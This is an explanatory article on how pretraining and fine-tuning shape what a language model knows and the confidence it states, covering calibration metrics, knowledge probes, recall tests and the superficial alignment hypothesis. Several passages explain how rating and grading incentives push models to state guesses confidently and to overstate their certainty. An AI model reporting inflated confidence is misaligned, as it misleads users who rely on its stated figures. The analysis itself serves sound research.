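# What a Language Model Knows and What Fine-Tuning Teaches It to Say: Consequences for Confidence Estimates

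## What is the difference between what a model knows and what it is taught to say?

A large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, learns most of its facts from an enormous body of general text. It learns how to answer questions in a useful form mainly from later training, in which developers use example answers and rewards. A model can therefore answer fluently and report high confidence on a subject it has learned almost nothing about.

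In an invented example, a user asks a model where Edda Malmqvist, a minor nineteenth-century botanical illustrator, was born. The model replies that she was born in Uppsala and adds "Confidence: 95%". She was actually born in Växjö. A false answer given as fact is usually called a hallucination. The town, the sentence stating it and the confidence number each have a different origin in the model's training.

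### Where the town came from

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long initial stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "Växjö" and the model gave that continuation a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to bring the penalty down, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

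P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(last token | all earlier tokens)

Pretraining produces a base model and rewards it for matching the text. When thousands of documents repeat a fact, a good match is usually a true statement. But Malmqvist's birthplace may appear in only one digitised parish history. One appearance changes the weights only a little, so most of the probability goes to towns that fit the other details in the question (a Swedish surname, botany and the nineteenth century). Uppsala, where Linnaeus taught, fits them very well.

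In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the errors a calibrated base model makes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The bound is roughly the share of these facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthplaces are a little easier because a surname suggests a country, but that clue also makes the wrong town plausible.

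### Where the sentence came from

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, teaches the model to reply "The capital of France is Paris."

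Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. This is also called instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but developers normally apply it only to the response. Suppose an example gives an obscure painter's birthplace in one plain sentence. The penalty falls as the model makes that sentence more likely, whether or not the base model could have produced the birthplace. The penalty does not distinguish between the fact, the format and the tone, so the example teaches all three together.

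Preference optimisation works on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss Lambert derives in full. In simplified notation it is:

loss = −log σ( β × [shift of preferred response − shift of rejected response] )

The "shift" of a response is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred response's shift increases relative to the rejected one's. An older method trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. In both methods, the reward depends on what raters prefer.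 A rater who cannot check Malmqvist's birthplace may well prefer "She was born in Uppsala" to "I'm not certain, possibly Uppsala" because it is clearer, and the training will then favour clear statements.

In the form of reinforcement learning now common for mathematics and code, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass a check. In Lambert's example, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match. Training then makes the token sequences that led to the reward more likely. The same rule applied to Malmqvist would give 1 for Växjö and 0 for Uppsala. It would also give 0 for "I don't know", which is a form of abstention, or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that this kind of grading always favors guessing over abstention, because even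 a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstention has an expected score of 0.

In practice, the stages of training are less distinct than this sequence suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then by a stage on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning came after that. The developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining text to prepare the models for post-training, so a "base model" of this kind has already been trained on many questions with answers. Comparing it with its fine-tuned version still isolates the effect of post-training, but doesn't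 show how a model changes when it is first trained to answer questions.

### Where the 95% came from

The characters "95%" are tokens like any others. *ConfTuner* (2025) builds its method on this fact. A model expresses its confidence as a sequence of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", rather than as a numerical value, and ordinary training does not explicitly teach it to make that sequence accurate. The number attached to Uppsala could therefore have several sources. It may reflect the many percentages in general text, where people tend to favour certain round figures, or a confident tone in the example responses used in post-training. It may also reflect some internal trace of how well the network has learned the fact. How much each source contributes has to be tested, and it determines whether the 95% is informative.

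### Parametric knowledge

Parametric knowledge is the set of facts that a model can draw from its weights (also called parameters) without looking anything up. Researchers test it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without a document or search tool. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls this task "closed-book question answering". If the user had pasted Malmqvist's encyclopaedia entry into the prompt, the model could have read the answer there, so a correct reply would not have shown whether the weights held the fact.

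A wrong answer to a closed-book question is harder to interpret than a right one, because the fact may not have been in the model's training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this doubt by accepting only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their pretraining text. A model may also have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it when the question is worded in an unfamiliar way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction between storage and retrieval in its definitions. A fact is therefore "known" if the base model can produce it under a stated test, and "unknown" otherwise. Malmqvist's birthplace is unknown in this sense even if a local historian in Växjö knows it.

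### Three kinds of confidence

Answer probability is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Suppose it splits "Uppsala" into "Upp", with probability 0.40, and "sala", with probability 0.99. Multiplying them gives 0.40. Long answers get low products simply because they contain more tokens, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead, as Kim and Kang (2026) do in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. For two tokens, that is the square root of the product, here 0.63. The same answer from the same model therefore has a confidence of 0.40 or 0.63, depending on the formula. The confidence also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang stress that an answer gets one probability after a bare question and another after a prompt that asks for a guess and a confidence.

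Answer probability is the probability of one exact wording, so "Uppsala" and "the city of Uppsala" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Sampled confidence avoids this problem because the researcher asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many replies agree in meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one method, which groups two replies together if each logically implies the other. If six of ten replies mean Uppsala, two Stockholm, one Lund and one Växjö, the sampled confidence in Uppsala is 0.6.

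Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or as a number, 95% in this case. Papers often call it verbalised confidence.

The Malmqvist answer has an answer probability of 0.40, a sampled confidence of 0.60 and a stated confidence of 0.95. These figures don't contradict each other because they describe different things. Answer probability describes one string of tokens in one context, while sampled confidence describes how the model's replies spread over different meanings. The stated confidence is itself generated text. In this reply the model produces it after "Uppsala", and it can follow habits of phrasing unrelated to the other two figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns against treating token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.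 It adds that users, and programs that act on a model's output, see only the generated text. The stated figure is often the only one they get.

None of the three is guaranteed to match the probability that an answer is true. A model that has absorbed a widespread error may repeat it in every sample, with a high answer probability and a stated confidence of 99%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A confidence score has to be compared with actual results to determine whether it means anything.

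### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. Calibration applies to many answers together, so the false reply about Malmqvist does not by itself show bad calibration. Even a calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers to which it assigns 95% confidence.

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten bands of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size:

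ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. All of it comes from overconfidence in the upper group.

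The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping, is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the 42 right answers at 0.9 adds 0.01, each of the 18 wrong ones adds 0.81, and each of the 40 answers at 0.5 adds 0.25. The total is 25 over 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a model that reported 0.5 for every answer.

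Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The example has 62 right and 38 wrong answers, which make 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 840 pairs and ties in 1,156, so the AUROC is (840 + 578) ÷ 2,356, or about 0.60.

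Now keep the 100 answers as they are and change only the confidence that the model attaches to them.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.5 for 40 (as above) | 0.12 | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for the same 60, 0.5 for the same 40 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |
| 0.62 for every answer | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for every right answer, 0.98 for every wrong one | 0.37 | 0.365 | 1.00 |

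Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error without changing AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Reporting 0.62 for every answer also gives an ECE of zero, since 62 of the 100 answers are right, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is slightly worse for the constant 0.62 than for the model with 0.9 lowered to 0.7 (0.236 against 0.226), because it depends on how well confidence separates better answers from worse ones as well as on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use a similar example of constant confidence, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

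The last row has the opposite fault. Its numbers are absurd as probabilities, but rejecting every answer below 0.985 would keep all the right answers and discard all the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration when a model is in use. That seems too harsh when the task is to decide which answers to withhold. A constant 0.62 doesn't help with that task, while a good ranking with badly scaled numbers needs only a sensible cut-off. But a reader who sees a single answer with "95%" beside it has no ranking to consult, so they need the number to be right.

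A model's stated confidence is useful only if it depends on what the model knows, so it should be high for facts the model has learned well and low for questions about Malmqvist. Post-training can change the confidence a model states without changing what it knows. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that post-training often leaves a model less well calibrated than its base version. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand example answers about other people, each ending in "Confidence: 95%". The model's stated confidence in Uppsala may rise from 60% to 95%, even though its weights hold no more information about Edda Malmqvist than before.

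## How can we test whether a model knows a fact?

The simplest test is to ask a question once and mark the answer. But a right answer may be a lucky guess, and a wrong one may come from an awkwardly worded question or an unlucky choice of tokens. More careful tests count right answers over many attempts, check whether the model's internal state ranks the right answer above wrong ones, or ask the model to complete the passage from which it probably learned the fact. These tests can give different results for the same fact.

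### Counting right answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted training questions by whether a base model already had the answers. They called their method SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) and applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions, such as "Where was [person] born?", built from entries in the Wikidata database.

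Because a base model may not answer a question on its own, each prompt began with four questions of the same kind and their answers. For example, one prompt gave the occupations of a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician before the question about Ron Konopka's occupation (he was a geneticist). The choice of examples affects the model's answer, so the researchers used ten random sets of examples for every question.

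With each set, they collected one greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the model samples tokens with the probabilities it assigned them. At 0.5, the procedure squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so a token that was a quarter as likely as the most probable one becomes a sixteenth as likely. Each question has 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers in total, which determine its category.

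| Category | Rule | Example | Right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
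| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

For the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda, which is correct, with some sets of examples and Belmopan, the national capital, with others. For Scott McGrew's occupation, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the sampled answers. For the location of Benedict, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County, Minnesota.

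Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model must have some association with a fact if it sometimes produces the right answer. That is less convincing for McGrew than for Toledo District, because journalism is a common occupation and a model with no information about McGrew might guess it once in 160 attempts. Results for different kinds of question also suggest that guessing plays a part. There are about 200 countries to choose from, and only 5% of the training questions that ask which country something is in are Unknown, compared with 53% of those that ask for a birthplace.

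The Unknown category can also include facts the model does have. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has about a 20% chance of never appearing in 160 independent samples. The marking adds further errors because it requires an exact match with the answer in the dataset. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four gave it at a different level of detail.

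Even so, the category predicts what the model can answer later. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on other questions, it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They compared SliCK with a method called P(True), which shows the model a proposed answer and measures the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. When both methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions that P(True) had labelled unknown. When SliCK used fewer than ten sets of examples, its Unknown category included more questions that the model could answer.

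### Ranking answers instead of generating them

A model might never produce an answer and still distinguish it from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a single question, they take every possible pair of one right and one plausible wrong answer and calculate:

K = (pairs in which S(right answer) > S(wrong answer)) ÷ (all pairs)

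S is any function that uses the model to score an answer. K is similar to AUROC, but is computed within one question instead of across a dataset. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, although the experiment used only one. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact, written K* = 1, if it ranks every pair correctly.

The result depends on S, and the researchers compared two types of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tested three of these: answer probability, a length-adjusted version of it, and P(True). Their internal score came from a probe, a small linear classifier that estimates whether a proposed answer is right. The probe takes as input the model's activations while the model processes the question and that answer. The researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average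 K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

The study tested three fine-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It left out occupations and countries because a model can guess them too easily. For each question, it collected a greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. Another language model marked the answers, and if the dataset's correct answer was missing, the study added it to the candidates.

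One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
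| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability orders only three of them correctly, because it ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none. The probe orders all eight correctly, so its discrimination on this question is perfect. But it gives every candidate a score below 0.5, even the right answers, so its scores would be poor estimates of the chance that each answer is right.

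Different tests give different verdicts on this fact, even with the same model and samples. Gemma's greedy answer is "BMW". "Volvo" appears occasionally among the 1,000 samples, but "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, never does. Under SliCK's exact-match rule, the fact would be Unknown. If "Volvo" counts as correct, the fact would be WeaklyKnown. According to the probe, Gemma knows it perfectly.

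The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the best external score was 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the answer's probability was below 1%.

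Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. When the researchers let the probe choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy answers. It reached 32.0% when they added correct answers that sampling had missed, but this requires already knowing the correct answers.

### Could the probe be adding the knowledge?

A probe is a trained model, so it might have learned the facts from its own training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For relations such as marriage, where the question and the answer both name a person, they made sure that nobody asked about in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. The probe therefore could not have learned the test facts directly.

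It could still have learned a shortcut from its training examples. If these had paired right answers with invented wrong ones, it might have learned to reject anything improbable. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, it might have learned to detect whether the model was generally confident. The researchers instead chose questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model gave to the same question at a high temperature.

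A probe could still take a shortcut by relying on probability, since the greedy answer will usually be the more probable of the two. But that shortcut would put answers the model never generates near the bottom of the list, so it can't explain the cases in which such an answer came first.

General clues are harder to rule out. Products often carry their maker's name, and a probe that had learned this could rank both Volvo answers first without any information about the B58. The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the external scores were not. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. P(True) was the best of these in every setting and accounts for Llama's small gap, so a better prompt for checking answers might narrow the gap for other models too. The experiment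 gives good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the outputs tested. The 40% figure is less certain because it depends on which external scores the study used.

### Stored facts that the model cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the text models produce, so they can also test closed models. They call the storage of a fact "encoding" and its retrieval "recall". Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

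In the test for encoding, the model receives the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. A second version ends the same text with a question about the bassist. The model answers each version eight times and passes a version if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version.

To test recall, they remove the article and ask the model four short questions. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the members of Friends Again. The model must answer all four correctly. They run this test both with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before the answer). The encoding test never allows thinking, because the model might work out a fact it had not stored.

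The results sort facts into five profiles. These are the percentages for four of the 13 models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Passes the recall test? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
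| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, frontier models at the time of the study, encode 95–98% of the facts. They fail to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even with thinking. The small Gemma model, by contrast, has not stored most of the facts.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one of two encoding questions but all four recall questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the gap still doesn't directly measure how much models have stored but cannot recall.

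Comparing direct and reverse questions by the same standard is more informative. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. When the questions came with four options, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any model. This suggests that the models had stored the connection but had difficulty producing the answer in the less familiar direction.

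Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. A model might write "Växjö" when it continues the parish history that mentions Edda Malmqvist, the illustrator in the earlier example, but answer "Uppsala" when a user asks where she was born.

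A passage can also help a model guess, and larger models are probably better at using its clues. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested recall with a much smaller hint. They gave six open models the definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words and asked for each word. The models never named 15–29% of the English words in 21 attempts, but could usually pick those words out of four options.

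Recognition alone is weak evidence, because a model can choose whichever option fits the definition best. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition well, the models chose the wrong word in 28–41% of cases. The researchers therefore gave the models the first letter of each missing English word and asked again. With the letter, the models produced the word 50 percentage points more often than in another round of attempts without it. A wrong first letter lowered the rate.

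Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" 21 times when the definition described "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it gave the right word in all 20 samples. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be searching for a word that fits both the letter and the definition, rather than retrieving one it already connected with the definition. Either way, the 21 wrong answers did not mean that the word was missing from the model.

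### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts, even though a question about a bassist's name, unlike a mathematics problem, has no steps to work through. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, and at most 20% of facts that were not encoded.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the reason with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not help more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones.

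One explanation for the benefit of reasoning is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. An experiment tested this by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. But filler never matched real reasoning over repeated samples, and very long filler made the results worse.

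The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that named the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model still answered correctly, but when they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts, which they call factual priming, accounted for most of the improvement from reasoning.

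Priming can also mislead, because the model generates the facts itself and some are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Difficult questions exaggerate this gap because they lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question.

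*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not reason as well as they could on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach models to more effectively retrieve stored knowledge. A fact can therefore go from unknown to known when the prompt or the model's reasoning changes, even if the model has received no new information about it.

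### Unknown under which test?

The result of a test can depend more on the method than on what the model knows. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to decide whether a model knows an answer, including answer probability, stated confidence, a probe and an added "none of the above" option. With Mistral-7B, shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions changed the verdict on 7% to 37% of questions, depending on the method.

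The stated-confidence and "none of the above" methods agreed on 54% of questions in one dataset and only 7% in another. Agreement can be this low when one method classifies nearly all questions as known and the other classifies nearly all as unknown.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even when individual facts are classified differently. Zhao and colleagues looked at whether the verdict on each question changed.

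"Unknown" therefore always means unknown under a given test, with a particular model, prompt, number of attempts and marking rule. This affects any claim about training a model on unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues used SliCK to compare fine-tuning on Known and Unknown examples, and their Unknown examples are facts that PaLM 2-S did not produce in 170 short answers without reasoning. Some of these facts were probably absent from the weights, while others may have been stored but not retrieved. Training on an Unknown example could teach the model a new fact or make a stored one easier to retrieve, and the experiment measures the average of both effects.

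The comparison is still useful. If the test misclassifies some facts at random, the Known and Unknown groups become more alike, so the errors would tend to hide a difference between them rather than create one. SliCK results can support the claim that training on answers the model could not produce has a certain effect. To claim that the effect comes from facts missing from the weights, researchers would also need to show that the model fails even when given the original passage or a strong hint.

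The labels also apply only to the model that was tested, so a list of facts unknown to PaLM 2-S cannot simply be reused for another base model. Because *Inside-Out* tested only post-trained models, it cannot show whether their hidden facts were equally hard to produce before post-training.

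## Does fine-tuning add knowledge or change how it is used?

A fine-tuned model often correctly answers questions that its base model got wrong. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, or it may only have taught the model to use what it had already learned in pretraining. The evidence differs for style, skills and facts.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses the knowledge it already has. According to the paper's "superficial alignment hypothesis", pretraining supplies nearly everything a model knows and can do. Alignment, which means training a model to respond as users want, only shows it which form its responses should take. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

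"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a Llama model with 65 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. In 43% of cases, they rated its response at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the leading model. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

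LIMA shows how little data it takes to produce responses that people like, but people can like a wrong answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, the first copy got 14.7% of problems right and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it rated the first copy's response better 84.4% of the time and the second's better 0.24% of the time.

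Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in individual tokens. They had a fine-tuned model respond to 1,000 prompts. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen. With Llama 2, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. Words that carried facts were usually the base model's first choice.

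This method makes the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote alone, because the base model always continues text that the fine-tuned model started. It also counts the word "However" as much as a digit that determines whether a sum is right. The researchers' second piece of evidence avoids both problems. Strong base models matched or beat some fine-tuned ones when given a prompt with three example responses, without any change to their weights.

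### Changing only the output layer

If post-training only restyles text, a change to the very last step of the network should reproduce its effects. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this with Llama 2. For each new token, the network's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer, a matrix W, then turns h into a score for every possible next token:

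scores = W × h

The researchers froze the base model and trained only an addition to the matrix, ΔW:

scores = (W + ΔW) × h

The model could now assign different probabilities to tokens in a given internal state, but the layers that compute this state from the text stayed the same. Training on new example responses might have added outside information, so the researchers instead trained ΔW to match the token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, the fine-tuned version.

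| Test | Model size | Base model | New output layer only | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
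| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer accounts for the whole effect on toxicity and harm. This makes sense because a refusal depends on its first few words, and the base and fine-tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response. In maths, the new layer accounts for only 53% of the improvement in the smaller model and 62% in the larger one.

One problem asked for the cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked through the items in order and correctly got $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The fully fine-tuned model gave the right total, $694. The base model's layers could therefore already support the multiplication, and a change of style was enough to make the model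 do it. The remaining improvement in maths needed changes deeper in the network.

Those deeper changes may still be small. In the experiment, a change counts as superficial if it fits in the output layer, but a slight adjustment elsewhere could also bring out an ability the model already had.

### How short a program is enough?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information it takes to adapt a model, wherever in the model the change happens. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches this level:

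C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) is the same as C(T, δ), except that the program can use a model's weights, θ, which don't count toward its length. In this framework, the hypothesis is that many tasks have a large C(T, δ) but a small C(T, δ | θ).

Suppose we want a program that solves problems such as "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" with 90% accuracy. A program written from scratch would need to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. A program with access to a language model might need only a short prompt and a few lines of code to run the model.

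No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, whose lengths set an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and others contain a small set of extra weights. Standard software libraries do not count towards the length.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. These experiments used versions of the Olmo models from before midtraining, so that stage's instruction data cannot explain the results.

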